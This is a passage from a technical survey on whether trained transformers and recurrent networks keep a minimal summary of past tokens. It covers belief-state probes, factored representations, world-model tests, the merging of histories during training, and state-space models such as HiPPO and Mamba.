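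*Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) examines a similar case for models that predict representations of future data. It compares a minimal four-state summary with a redundant eight-state one that predicts the next step equally well. A test of whether the history could still improve the prediction showed practically no gain for either summary, so it couldn't detect the redundancy. The bottleneck could detect it because the smaller summary had 1.3378 units of information about the history and the larger one had 1.7356.

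Predictive rate-distortion theory describes the best summaries of the past when some error is acceptable, a case that Shalizi and Crutchfield left open. *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2019) defines the rate R(D) as the smallest mutual information I[past; R] between the past and a summary R whose average distortion is at most D. If distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution over futures and the one predicted from the summary, the rate at zero distortion is the statistical complexity.

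For the Even Process, the curve is a straight line, R(D) = 0.918 − D, until the rate reaches zero. A summary that records the causal state at random half the time, and is otherwise blank, lies on this line, with rate and distortion both 0.459 bits. The standard next-token training loss measures distortion one token at a time and has no term for the rate.

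## What have experiments on transformers found?

The next-token loss does not penalize memory, so only experiments can show how much of the past a trained transformer keeps. Most experiments have looked for the belief state, which is the probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states of the source. Very few have looked for information that such an observer would discard.

### Belief states in the residual stream

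Shai and colleagues found belief states in transformers in 2024. They trained small transformers to predict the next token in sequences generated by hidden Markov models, whose belief states they could calculate exactly. They ran every possible input through each transformer and recorded the residual stream at every position. They then used linear regression to find a matrix W and a vector c that bring Wa + c closest to the correct beliefs across all recorded vectors a.

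One of their sources was Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. A belief about its hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so each belief is a point in a triangle. Together, these points form a fractal. The model's residual stream had 64 dimensions, and in the final layer the regression found a plane on which the vectors formed almost the same fractal.

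A flexible enough regression can produce a pattern that isn't in the data, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. When they fitted the regression to 20% of the vectors and applied it to the other 80%, the fractal still appeared. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each history had the wrong one, the regression mapped every vector to the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the model's loss fell.

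For Mess3, different beliefs always give different next-token probabilities, so a model needs the belief to predict the next token. The Random-Random-XOR process is a harder test. It emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point can pass through 36 beliefs. Once the observer knows where the three-bit blocks start, only five remain, each certain of one hidden state. Three of them give even odds for the next bit: the one at the start of a block, the one after a first bit of 0, and the one after a first bit of 1. The two that follow a first bit differ only in what they imply about the bit after next.

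The regression could not recover these beliefs from any single layer, including the final one. It could when Shai and colleagues joined the vectors from all the layers at a position into one vector. The distances between beliefs as the transformer represented them closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95). They matched the distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The model therefore represented differences that matter only for later tokens.

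The result for the final layer agrees with Hu and colleagues' theorem that this layer needs to determine only the next token. But it is weak evidence that the network removes the other distinctions from one layer to the next, because no single lower layer contained the full set of beliefs in linear form either.

### What the regression leaves out

The Mess3 regression identifies a plane but does not measure what the other 62 dimensions contain. If the model had also stored the last ten tokens in those dimensions, the regression would have found the same plane and fractal.

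Mess3 also has very few histories that a model could merge. If each hidden state produces its own most likely token 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, and the source moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.15, then the belief after AB is (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). After BA, the first two numbers are swapped. All nine two-token histories give different beliefs, and longer histories add new points to the fractal. A minimal summary would have to distinguish nearly all of these histories, so a test on Mess3 can hardly tell it from a complete record.

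Random-Random-XOR is more suitable because many histories share each of its 36 beliefs. In the plots, the vectors for one belief form a cloud around their average. The size of that cloud in the full vector, relative to the distances between clouds, would indicate how much the model keeps beyond the belief. The comparison of distances doesn't measure this.

Shai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their sources had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and they did not test whether the models used the beliefs to make predictions. They also point out that a full belief about a board game or a natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A model of such data would have to lose part of the belief, which differs from dropping information that the belief doesn't contain.

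### Adding up evidence from separate tokens

The fractal in the final layer doesn't show how the model computed it. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out the steps for one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. Attention adds a separate correction for each token, and the feedforward layer turns the sum into something close to the correct belief.

The sum is already a good approximation. For the history AB and the probabilities above, it gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), while the correct belief is (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). Across all histories, these small errors produce a fractal visibly different from that of the correct beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues predicted this fractal from the formula and then found it in the vectors between attention and the feedforward layer. The feedforward layer stretches some regions and squeezes others until the fractal matches the belief fractal. Separate regions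 stay separate, so this step does not appear to merge histories.

The attention step loses some information. A token ten places back has only about 0.25% of the weight of the current one, so two histories that differ only that far back produce almost the same sum. In this case, the weight on old tokens falls at the same rate as the source makes them irrelevant. A head whose weights depend only on distance can do that, but it could not drop a particular token as soon as that token stopped mattering.

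The same formula fails completely on Random-Random-XOR because every correction from an earlier position is zero. An observer who doesn't know the phase learns nothing about the current hidden state from a single earlier token, since only combinations of tokens carry information about the state. A transformer therefore has to combine tokens before it can use them, which may be why the beliefs for this process are spread over several layers.

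### Fewer dimensions without fewer distinctions

Later experiments measured the size of the representation as well as its content. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent sources running side by side. Three were versions of Mess3, and two were a process called Bloch Walk, whose state also takes three numbers to describe. At each step the five sources together produced one of 432 tokens, and the token's label gave no indication that it had five parts.

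An observer could keep one belief about the combined state of all five sources. There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so this belief varies in 242 dimensions. The observer could instead keep a separate belief about each source. Each of these varies in two dimensions, for a total of ten. Because the sources are independent, the five separate beliefs determine the combined one.

The transformers learned to represent a separate belief about each source rather than one combined belief. Accounting for 95% of the variance in the residual stream took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. Separate beliefs would need 10 by this measure, and the combined belief 135. The beliefs about different sources also occupied nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream.

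Something in training favours low-dimensional representations, at least on these sources, and it isn't weight decay or lack of space. Shai and colleagues used no weight decay, and they saw much the same result in models with 480 dimensions, enough for the whole combined belief.

A low-dimensional representation can still distinguish every history. The five separate beliefs and the combined belief sort histories into the same classes, so they differ only in geometry. The token embeddings, for example, had about 12 important dimensions after training, the number needed to record all five parts of a token (two for each of the three Mess3 parts and three for each of the two Bloch Walk parts). Twelve dimensions are enough to give each of the 432 tokens its own position, so the embeddings became much simpler without having to merge any tokens.

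Variance is also a poor measure of information. Suppose a vector has a total variance of 1 and stores an old coin flip as +0.1 or −0.1 in a direction where nothing else varies. The flip accounts for only 1% of the variance, which falls within the 5% that the measure ignores, but a linear probe could read it perfectly.

Shai and colleagues also made the five sources harder to separate by replacing some tokens at random. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so beliefs about the sources become correlated, and five separate beliefs no longer contain all the useful information. At every noise level tested, the transformers still reached about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavier noise, they later expanded to more dimensions and recovered some of the missing information. These models refined a summary that was initially too coarse, because doing so lowered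 the loss, rather than pruning one that was too detailed.

A later paper, *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the work to sources that influence each other. Its "agents" are small random machines that receive each other's output as input. With two agents, a linear probe recovered the belief about each with an R² of at least 0.992. With five agents in a ring, the combined belief would have needed 124 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance, about 11 times as many as the separate beliefs. The number of dimensions the transformers used was within one of the number needed for the separate beliefs.

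The researchers also tested whether the model uses these beliefs by replacing the part of the residual stream that represented one agent with the belief from a different history and leaving the rest alone. This moved the predictions about 98% of the way to those that an ideal observer would make with the new belief. The rest of the vector may still have contained information about the old history, but any such information therefore had little influence on the next prediction. The method did not work well for every process they tried.

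One result in the paper hints at redundancy. For another pair of agents, the separate beliefs fit into 8 dimensions, but the transformers needed 16 on average to reach 95% of the variance, with a range of 10 to 21 across five versions of the process. The extra dimensions could contain defunct information, or the same beliefs in a curved or partly processed form, which takes up more dimensions without separating more histories. The paper also notes a problem in the other direction, which is that a count based on variance misses features that share dimensions with others.

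### Three values where the true belief takes five

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) report a case that at first looks like too much compression. They trained 45 transformers, with 4,051 parameters each, on groups of three tokens. One token gives the value of a "parent" variable, plus or minus, and the other two give the values of its "children", each of which matches the parent with a fixed probability. The tokens come in random order, so the model often sees one or both children before the parent and has to infer the parent's value.

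If each child matches the parent 80% of the time, the children are evidence about the parent in the same way that tosses are evidence about the unknown coin. The probability that the parent is a plus is 0.8 after one plus child, 0.94 after two, and 0.5 if the two children disagree. It is 0.2 after one minus child and 0.06 after two, so the belief about an unseen parent can take five values.

After the attention layer, the direction in the residual stream that represents this belief takes only three values: plus, minus and undecided. Because attention averages, two pluses give the same result as one. One child and two agreeing children therefore have the same value in this direction, although they require different predictions.

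The missing information is in another part of the vector, which uses three vectors that add up to zero to record which of the three variables have appeared. If these have equal length, the average of the two child vectors is half as long as either one alone. Layer normalization, the model's last step before the output layer, rescales the whole vector to a standard size. A shorter vector is scaled up more, and the belief grows with it. If the variable vectors made up the whole length, two agreeing children would double the log-odds on the parent, as Bayes' rule requires. In the trained models, the variable vectors accounted for most of the effect.

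So the belief direction doesn't distinguish some histories that have different futures, although the vector does. An experimenter who looked only at this direction would wrongly conclude that the model had merged those histories. When Mohammadpour and Franke withheld the two-children case for one set of tokens during training, the vector shrank only 67% as much for that set as for the others, and the model was underconfident there.

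The same experiment contains one of the better signs of harmless merging, though it was not designed to look for it. When the children disagree, either one can be the plus and either can come first, which gives four histories with the same future. Attention gave the two tokens almost equal weight in either order, and the embeddings represented each child's value in nearly the same way, so the four averages must be almost the same. Such merging is easy when a task is symmetrical and one uniform average solves most of it, and these models had only 16 dimensions.

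### Do models treat routes to the same place alike?

Experiments can also compare a model's predictions after equivalent histories, without examining its vectors. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this with transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. If two routes have reached the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are valid for both, so a model that has learned the map should accept the same turns after each.

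For each test, Vafa and colleagues chose two such routes and sampled 30 continuations from the model after one of them. They then checked whether the model also gave every turn in those continuations a probability above 1% after the other route. If any turn failed, the pair scored zero. They call the average score "compression precision". A companion test, "distinction recall", uses continuations that are valid in one situation but not in another. It measures how many of these the model also treats differently in the two situations.

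| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A probe of the random-walk model could find the current location 99% of the time. The model told different situations apart almost perfectly, but it treated equivalent routes alike in only half of the tests. In the other half, its predictions depended on details of the route that no longer mattered. When Vafa and colleagues compared just the next turn, the model scored 100%, so the differences appeared only in its predictions of later turns.

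The scoring makes these failures look more frequent than they were. If every sampled continuation had the same independent chance of failing, a score of 0.50 would mean that about 2.3% of continuations failed, and a score of 0.10 would mean about 7.4%.

The test itself may also explain the low scores for shortest paths, because many of its routes wander in ways that a shortest path never does. Training gives a model no information about what should follow such a route, so even a perfect predictor of the training data could answer arbitrarily. This explanation is weaker for random walks, which can take almost any legal route. The difference between the models mattered in practice. When Vafa and colleagues replaced each move with a random legal one 1% of the time, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% for the shortest-path model but stayed at 99% for the random-walk model.

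The contrast was even sharper in Othello, where a transformer trained on artificial games had a compression precision of 0.98 and one trained on championship games had 0.00. Random legal moves depend only on the board, but real players' moves may also depend on their style and plans, which earlier moves can reveal. Two championship games that reach the same board might then belong to different causal states, and a good predictor should treat them differently. This can't explain all of the championship model's errors, because it also often failed to distinguish different boards, with a distinction recall of 0.27.

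Vafa and colleagues tried a similar test on large language models of the time, using puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a compression precision of only 0.21. These models are now far out of date, so the scores are useful mainly as evidence that a model can answer well without treating equivalent histories consistently.

A high score does not show whether a model's vectors contain redundant information. The model trained on artificial Othello games could have scored 0.98 even if its vectors contained the entire move order.

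### Coin flips that no longer matter

The most direct test would give a model information that is useful for a while and then becomes useless, and check whether it disappears. An informal 2026 experiment, which its author described in a forum post, did this with toy transformers. The source included a coin flip that influenced the sequence for some time and then had no effect on what followed.

The flip remained readable in the residual stream long after it no longer mattered, although the author had expected the model to drop it. To check that the model no longer used it, the author erased the direction separating the average vector after heads from the average vector after tails. This did not make predictions worse. Erasing the flip while it still mattered raised the loss sharply, so the method did remove something the model relied on then.

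The author then trained models with a narrower residual stream to test whether limited space would make them lose the flip. Narrowing alone did not have this effect with one coin, but when there were many coins, the narrower models lost some of the defunct flips, starting with the oldest.

Each position builds its vector afresh, so attention had to fetch the old flip again at every later position. The model therefore kept using some of its computation on a useless fact, which fits Rofin and colleagues' idea of circuit sharing. Narrowing the vector didn't stop this, because the flip remained in the cache.

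The order in which the flips were lost, oldest first, is harder to interpret. All the defunct flips were equally useless for prediction, so ranking information by its predictive value would not favor the recent ones. Attention that weakens with distance, as in the Mess3 models, would produce this order without any such ranking.

This evidence is thin because it comes from one person's experiments on toy models, reported in a forum post without the checks a paper goes through. The erasure test is also limited, because removing one direction leaves any traces of the flip in other directions. Still, the two basic findings, that the flip stays readable and that erasing it does no harm, are what one would expect from a loss that ignores redundant information.

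*Towards Computational Provenance* (Belay, 2026) looked for a distinction that a model never needs. The task was to compute a number z from 0 to 15, use it in a second sum, and give the remainder of the result after division by 8. Only the remainder of z after division by 8 affects the answer, so a model can answer correctly without distinguishing 4 from 12. Three transformers trained only on the answers learned the task perfectly. In the one that Belay examined, linear probes did not recover an intermediate value well enough to meet the standard set in advance. The model may never have computed the full value, which would be easier than removing a distinction that was once useful, or it may have stored the value in a form that a linear probe can't read.

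### Which results bear on minimality?

A result is evidence about minimality only if it would have been different in a model that kept more useless information about the past. The coin experiment is the most relevant by this standard but has the weakest documentation, while the best-documented experiments are the least relevant.

| Result | Bearing on minimality |
|---|---|
| Belief geometry for Mess3 and Random-Random-XOR | None. The regression would find the same geometry if the vectors also held the full history. |
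| Mess3 beliefs built from separate corrections | Slight. Old tokens fade, at the rate at which the source makes them irrelevant. |
| Separate beliefs about several sources | Indirect. Defunct information can't take up much of the variance, but it can still be readable. |
| Replacing one agent's belief | Indirect. Other information in the vector has little effect on the next prediction, but may still be there. |
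| Three-valued belief direction | None from the three values, since the rest of the vector supplies what is missing. The near-identical averages for equivalent histories are weak evidence of merging. |
| Equivalent taxi routes and Othello games | One-sided. Different predictions can show that a model has not learned an equivalence, but matching predictions don't show that it discarded anything. |
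| Defunct coin flips | Direct. The vectors contained readable information that no later prediction needed. |

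## Does a recurrent network have to compress?

A recurrent network can use the past only through its recurrent state, so the state after each token must already contain everything from the past that later predictions depend on. If the network predicts perfectly, its state can't be coarser than the causal states, but it can be finer.

### Correct predictions require a sufficient state

Suppose a network updates its state by the rule s′ = F(s, x), where x is the new token, and predicts the next token from the state alone. Suppose also that its prediction is correct after every history the source can produce. Then any two histories that lead to the same state have the same distribution over the next L tokens, for every L. The proof is by induction on L.

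1. For L = 1, the network makes the same prediction after both histories because it has only the state to go on. Both predictions are correct, so the true next-token distributions match.
2. Assume the claim holds for some L. Let h and h′ be two histories that lead to state s, and consider a continuation made up of a token a and a string w of L more tokens. Its probability is P(a|h) · P(w|ha) after h, and P(a|h′) · P(w|h′a) after h′.
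3. By step 1, P(a|h) and P(a|h′) are equal. If they are zero, the whole continuation has probability zero in both cases.
4. Otherwise, ha and h′a are both histories the source can produce, and both lead to the state F(s, a). By assumption, w then has the same probability after each. The two products are equal, so the claim also holds for L + 1.

The state is therefore sufficient for the whole future, so by the refinement lemma it refines the causal states. Shalizi and Shalizi, in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, state the same result for any recursive statistic. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* uses a similar induction for transformers trained to have recursive states.

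Step 4 works only because the later predictions are also correct. On the source that repeats a letter after a dash, a recurrent network that merged A and B would still predict the dash correctly but would lose 1 bit on the repeated letter.

The proof allows two different states to have the same future. Shalizi and Shalizi's algorithm explicitly searches for the minimal statistic. It starts with a single state and splits it only where next-token distributions differ in the data. It then splits states further until each state and token together determine the next state. With enough data from the Even Process, it finds the correct two states. Gradient descent on a recurrent network has no comparable rule that favours fewer states.

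### Three recurrent solutions to the Even Process

Suppose a text from the Even Process begins just after a 0, so that the first state is A (an even number of 1s since the last 0) and there are no transient states. Here are three recursive updates that can track the source's state.

The state can be stored in one bit, b, which is 0 in state A and 1 in state B. When token x arrives, b becomes 1 if x − b is greater than 1/2, and 0 otherwise. So b becomes 1 only when a 1 arrives in state A, as it should. A single artificial neuron with a threshold can compute this.

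Let a **counter** c hold the number of 1s so far, with the update c ← c + x. Every completed block of 1s has even length, so the total has the same parity as the current run, and c never needs to return to zero. The count has an entropy of about 6.1 bits after 1,000 tokens, and this grows by one bit each time the text quadruples in length. The common 16-bit floating-point format can't represent 2,049, so a counter stored that way would stick at 2,048, after about 3,000 tokens.

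A contracting average starts with h = 0 and applies the update h ← (h + x)/2 for each token x. After 011, h is 0.75, or 0.11 in binary. After 0110, it is 0.375, or 0.011 in binary. Each update moves the binary digits one place to the right and puts the new token in front, so the digits of h are the history in reverse order. The number of 1s before the first 0 gives the causal state.

With unlimited precision, the third update keeps every token. With only 16 binary digits, h stores the last 16 tokens, which don't determine the causal state if they are all 1s. To produce such a run, the source must emit a 1 from state A eight times, whichever state it starts from. This has probability 1/2⁸, so it happens at 1 position in 256. The best prediction there gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, and the average loss rises by about 0.001 bits per token.

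| Recurrent state | Entropy after 1,000 tokens, in bits | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | 0.918 | Exact |
| Count of 1s | about 6.1 | Exact until the count outgrows its number format |
| h with unlimited precision | about 667 | Exact |
| h with 16 binary digits | about 11.6 | Uncertain at 1 position in 256 |

The last of these is both too fine and too coarse. It holds more than ten times as much information as the causal state, yet it sometimes lacks the one bit needed for prediction. Because its size is fixed, it has to discard tokens, and it discards the oldest rather than the least useful.

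The size limit can also be very loose. A state with 256 coordinates of 16 bits each could nominally store a complete record of about 6,000 tokens of the Even Process.

### Untrained networks sort histories by their endings

Before any training, a recurrent network behaves similarly to the contracting average. *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, by Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, studies the update r ← ρr + (1 − ρ)x, which is the same rule when ρ is 1/2. It also shows that ordinary networks behave similarly when they start with small weights, which is the standard practice.

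Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková give the argument in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*. With small weights, each token's update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some C below 1. If two histories end in the same n tokens, the network applies the same n updates to both, so the distance between their states is multiplied by at most Cⁿ. Histories with a long common ending therefore produce states that are close together, whatever came before that ending.

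Their networks had 16 sigmoid units and initial weights between −0.5 and 0.5. A sigmoid has a slope of at most 1/4, and a random weight matrix of this kind typically stretches a vector by a factor of no more than about 2.3, so C is about 0.58. After ten shared tokens, less than 0.5% of the original distance remains.

Closeness of this kind has little to do with causal states. In the contracting average, the histories 000 and 110 both lead to state A, but their values are h = 0 and h = 0.375. The histories 01111 and 011111 lead to different states, but their values are 0.9375 and 0.96875. A minimal summary would merge the first pair and must separate the second, yet the first pair is 12 times as far apart.

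The histories lead to states that are close but distinct. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén argue that a recurrent network with random weights and an activation function such as tanh almost surely gives a different state to each sequence of a given length. This supports extending the injectivity argument from transformers to recurrent networks, at least before training.

Sorting sequences by their endings is often a good start for prediction. To measure how good, Tiňo and colleagues grouped the states of an untrained network into up to 300 clusters and counted which symbols followed each cluster in the training data. They compared the resulting predictions with those of a variable-length Markov model, which predicts from the most recent symbols and uses more of them in some contexts than in others. One dataset recorded changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, coded as four symbols. The other was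 an artificial language in which every 1 must later be closed by a 3 and every 2 by a 4, like nested brackets.

| Predictor | Laser, loss in bits per symbol | Nested language, loss in bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Variable-length Markov model | 0.40 | 1.24 |
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.34 | 1.36 |
| Trained networks | 0.28 | 1.04 |

On the laser data, untrained networks achieved most of the predictive performance of trained ones. Training helped more on the nested language, where recent symbols are not enough for prediction and the lowest possible loss was about 0.95 bits. Tiňo and colleagues conclude that a trained network should always be compared with an untrained one before anyone attributes its states to training.

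A network that remains a contraction can't learn the Even Process exactly. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* proves that a machine that sees only a fixed number of recent tokens can approximate any such network as closely as desired. But a 0 followed by L ones and a 0 followed by L + 1 ones share their last L tokens and need predictions that differ by 1/2. As L grows, the network's states after these two sequences get closer together, so its output would have to change ever more steeply between them. For the contracting average with L = 16, the slope would have to be at least 65,536. In the one-bit solution, a 1 swaps the two states and leaves the distance between them unchanged, so the network isn't a contraction and avoids this problem.

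Training has to move the network out of this regime, and the contraction makes that difficult. The factor C also limits how strongly an old state affects the current one, and therefore how much gradient travels back. With C = 0.58, at most 0.002% of the gradient remains after 20 steps, so the network gets almost no signal that an older token would have been useful. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) compared the usual training method, which sends gradients back through every update, with one that gives the network target states computed by a transformer. The usual method did worse on all five synthetic tasks, and it worked less well as sequences got longer, even when the task was only to retrieve one item. A recurrent network may therefore forget a token that is still relevant because training never connected the token to its later use.

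### Training can merge equivalent histories

The clearest evidence that training can also merge histories for the right reason comes from *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025). Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with one recurrent layer of 100 units on the streaming parity task, using all strings of up to 10 bits. In this task, the network reads a string of bits and must output 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd.

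At each stage of training, van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton from the network. They treated hidden vectors within a small distance of each other as one state and recorded which state each bit led to. At first the automaton had few states, and their outputs were random. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training string. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states merged until the automaton was finite, and the network began to give correct answers on strings of every length tested, up to 10,000 bits.

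In total, 103,460 pairs of histories merged. In every pair, the two histories required the same outputs after every possible continuation. This is the condition for two histories to share a causal state, except that it uses correct outputs instead of future tokens.

Their explanation starts with two histories that have nearby hidden vectors and need the same outputs. Let D be the squared distance between the vectors. Let q be the squared difference between the network's outputs for the two histories, averaged over continuations and divided by D, so that q measures how sensitive the outputs are to the difference between the vectors. Training must bring the average squared difference in output, qD, to zero. It can lower D by moving the vectors together, or lower q by making the outputs less sensitive to the difference between them.

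In van Rossem and Saxe's simplified model, gradient descent does both at once. Whenever q falls by some amount, D falls by k times that amount, where

k = N × (learning speed of the hidden vectors) / (learning speed of the outputs),

and N is the number of continuations in the training data. The process stops when either quantity reaches zero. If D starts below kq, it gets there first and the histories merge. Otherwise q gets there first, and the vectors stay apart.

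For example, suppose D starts at 4 and q at 1. With k = 1, q reaches zero when D is still 3, so the network keeps a distinction that doesn't affect its outputs. With k = 10, D reaches zero when q is still 0.6. If the two histories require different outputs after some continuation, the model predicts that they never merge, for any k.

This fits with the loss having no gradient at a solution that keeps redundant distinctions. Merging happens before training reaches a solution, while the network's outputs for the two histories still differ. Once the outputs agree, any distance left between the two vectors is permanent in this model.

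### When histories fail to merge

Whether histories merge depends on the data, the initial weights and the length of the histories. More training data gives more continuations and a larger k. Smaller initial weights bring vectors closer together at each step, so long histories start with a smaller D. The change from merging to not merging is abrupt. With too little data or large initial weights, the network still fits the training strings, but it keeps the complete tree and does no better than chance on strings of 100 bits.

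Even successful networks kept redundant states. Short histories often failed to merge because the network had applied too few updates to bring their vectors together. Some longer ones also stayed apart, perhaps because their vectors never came close during training. The final automaton had far more states than the two that parity requires, but a standard minimization algorithm reduced it to two. To work on strings of any length, a network needs only enough mergers for every bit to lead to a state that already exists.

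Training therefore moved these networks towards the minimal summary, but they did not reach it. The evidence comes from parity and from tasks based on random automata, where each string has one correct answer. Networks trained to predict a random source could behave differently, because their training targets are noisy. The theory also treats the hidden vectors as freely adjustable and considers only two at a time.

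van Rossem and Saxe also trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction with remainders. They found no clear merging in its hidden vectors, though its attention patterns first multiplied and then merged in a similar way. One reason for the difference may be that a merger has less effect in a transformer. If two histories reach the same recurrent state, they stay together after every continuation. If they reach the same vector at one position of a transformer, later positions can still tell them apart by reading the cache.

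### Learning one update or many solutions

A network that reuses one update should learn from less data than one that needs a new solution for each input length. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on modular addition, where the model adds a list of numbers and gives the remainder after division by m. With m = 2, the task is parity. They compared a six-layer transformer with two recurrent models, an LSTM and a dense state-space model. The state-space model multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the input.

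The models learned from one of three kinds of training target:

- only the final answer;
- all the running totals, written out after the input (chain of thought);
- the running total at each number as it arrives (aligned targets).

For each combination, Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. The runs covered three learning rates and five random seeds, and the test examples had the same range of lengths as the training examples. The whole study took more than 200,000 training runs. These are the results for parity with lists of 2 to 20 bits:

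| Model | Final answer only | Chain of thought | Aligned targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Not learned | 744 | about 2,000 |
| LSTM | 64 | about 13,400 | 2 |
| Dense state-space model | 38 | Not learned | 2 |

Aligned targets suit the recurrent models because these targets show the correct state after every update. Two lists are enough because each contains many examples of the same few transitions. With m = 5, the LSTM needed 80 lists and the dense model 10, while the transformer needed about 2 million. As the maximum list length rose from 5 to 30, the number of lists the LSTM needed fell from 153 to 47.

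Chain of thought suits the transformer, which can read its own earlier totals. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the recurrent models' difficulty to their limited memory, and chain of thought does require a larger causal state. When the model must write out all the totals after reading 20 bits, each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs requires a different answer. A sufficient state at the end of the input must therefore hold all 20 bits, whereas the final answer alone requires only 1.

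Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much models share between lengths. They added up the training examples that separate models needed for each length, then divided the total by the number that one model needed for all lengths together. A ratio well above 1 means learning one length helps with others. For addition modulo 5, both recurrent models had ratios well above 1 when trained with either final answers or aligned targets, but only about 1 when trained with chain of thought.

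The transformer's ratio was about 1 or lower in every format. With chain of thought it was 0.28, so one model for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as all the separate models combined. Mamba also did poorly with chain of thought. In the other two formats, it shared slightly more across lengths than the transformer, but much less than the LSTM or the dense model. A recurrent architecture therefore does not ensure a reusable update. Mamba's recurrence is linear and more restricted than the dense model's.

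The models that shared more also generalized better to longer lists. On lists twice as long as any in training, the transformer's accuracy was close to chance in every format. With aligned targets, the LSTM was almost always correct for m up to 20, and the dense model was almost always correct for every m tested, up to 100.

These results show that the recurrent models learned an update they could reuse, but not that their states were minimal. Success on longer lists is evidence against a plain running sum, because longer lists would give the output layer totals that never occurred in training. But a model could still succeed on them if its state held the last few numbers along with the correct remainder.

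### Is the recurrent state a minimal sufficient statistic?

Ebrahimi and colleagues call a recurrent network's tendency to update its state step by step an "induction bias". They define it formally by the equation

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, hₜ) = p(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ),

where hₜ is the hidden state, which they describe as a minimal sufficient statistic for the next token.

A state that satisfies the equation is sufficient for predicting the next token, meaning that once the state is known, the earlier tokens don't improve the prediction. The state doesn't have to be minimal. On the Even Process, the one-bit state, the counter, the contracting average with unlimited precision and the full history all satisfy the equation.

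A transformer's final vector also satisfies this equation. If p stands for the model's own probabilities, the equation holds for any weights, because that vector is the output layer's only input. If p stands for the true probabilities, it holds for the final vector of any perfect next-token predictor. It almost surely holds even for an untrained transformer, because by the injectivity theorem the final vector determines the whole history. The equation therefore can't explain why the two architectures behaved so differently in the experiments.

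The verbal description is more accurate because it concerns how the state changes. Formally, it requires hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, xₜ₊₁), with the same F at every step. Hu and colleagues constructed a perfect predictor that violates this condition. Its vector is the same after A as after B but differs between AC and BC, so no function of the vector and the new token can produce both later vectors.

Even this condition needs a limit on the complexity of F. If a transformer gives every text a different final vector, some F always exists, because F could recover the entire text from the vector, add the new token and run the transformer again. A recurrent network has to compute F directly, with the same small set of operations for every token.

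## How do state-space models and hybrids differ?

A state-space model is a recurrent network whose new state is a linear function of the old one. Linearity lets the model process all tokens of a training text in parallel, but it restricts which summaries the model can maintain. Hybrids combine state-space layers with a few attention layers, which can look up information the recurrent state has lost.

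### From recording the past to selecting from it

Early designs aimed to record the past, whatever its use for prediction. Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, treat the input as a curve over time and store the coefficients of the polynomial that best fits the curve so far. If every past moment has equal weight in the fit, the update is

cₖ₊₁ = (I − M/k)cₖ + (1/k)b fₖ,

where fₖ is the k-th input, c is a vector of N coefficients and I is the identity matrix. The matrix M and the vector b follow from the choice of polynomials, so they don't depend on the data.

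The two coins show what such a state keeps. Let each A be +1 and each B be −1. With one coefficient, the state is the running average of the inputs, and multiplying it by the number of tosses gives the count difference. A second coefficient adds the trend:

| History | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| AAB | 0.33 | −1.15 |
| ABA | 0.33 | 0 |
| BAA | 0.33 | 1.15 |

All three histories have the same future, but the second coefficient differs depending on whether the As came early or late. Each further coefficient adds detail to the record of the past. The design minimizes the squared error in reconstructing the input, which doesn't depend on the future.

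Gu and colleagues also derive updates that give recent inputs more weight. One of these, with a single coefficient, is c ← (1 − Δ)c + Δf. When Δ = 1/2, this is the contracting average from the previous section, which stores the history in its binary digits. If Δ can depend on the current input and state, the update becomes a gated recurrent network, which can forget more at some tokens than at others.

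Later state-space models learned their matrices from data, but for several years they still used the same ones at every token: hₜ = Mhₜ₋₁ + bxₜ. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, describe a task that this design fails. The model must repeat certain tokens in order and leave out the filler between them, which varies in length. A fixed update can't store the important tokens and skip the filler, because it processes every token the same way.

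Mamba therefore computes parts of the update from the current token. For one coordinate of the state, a simplified form is

hₜ = exp(−aΔₜ)hₜ₋₁ + Δₜbₜxₜ,

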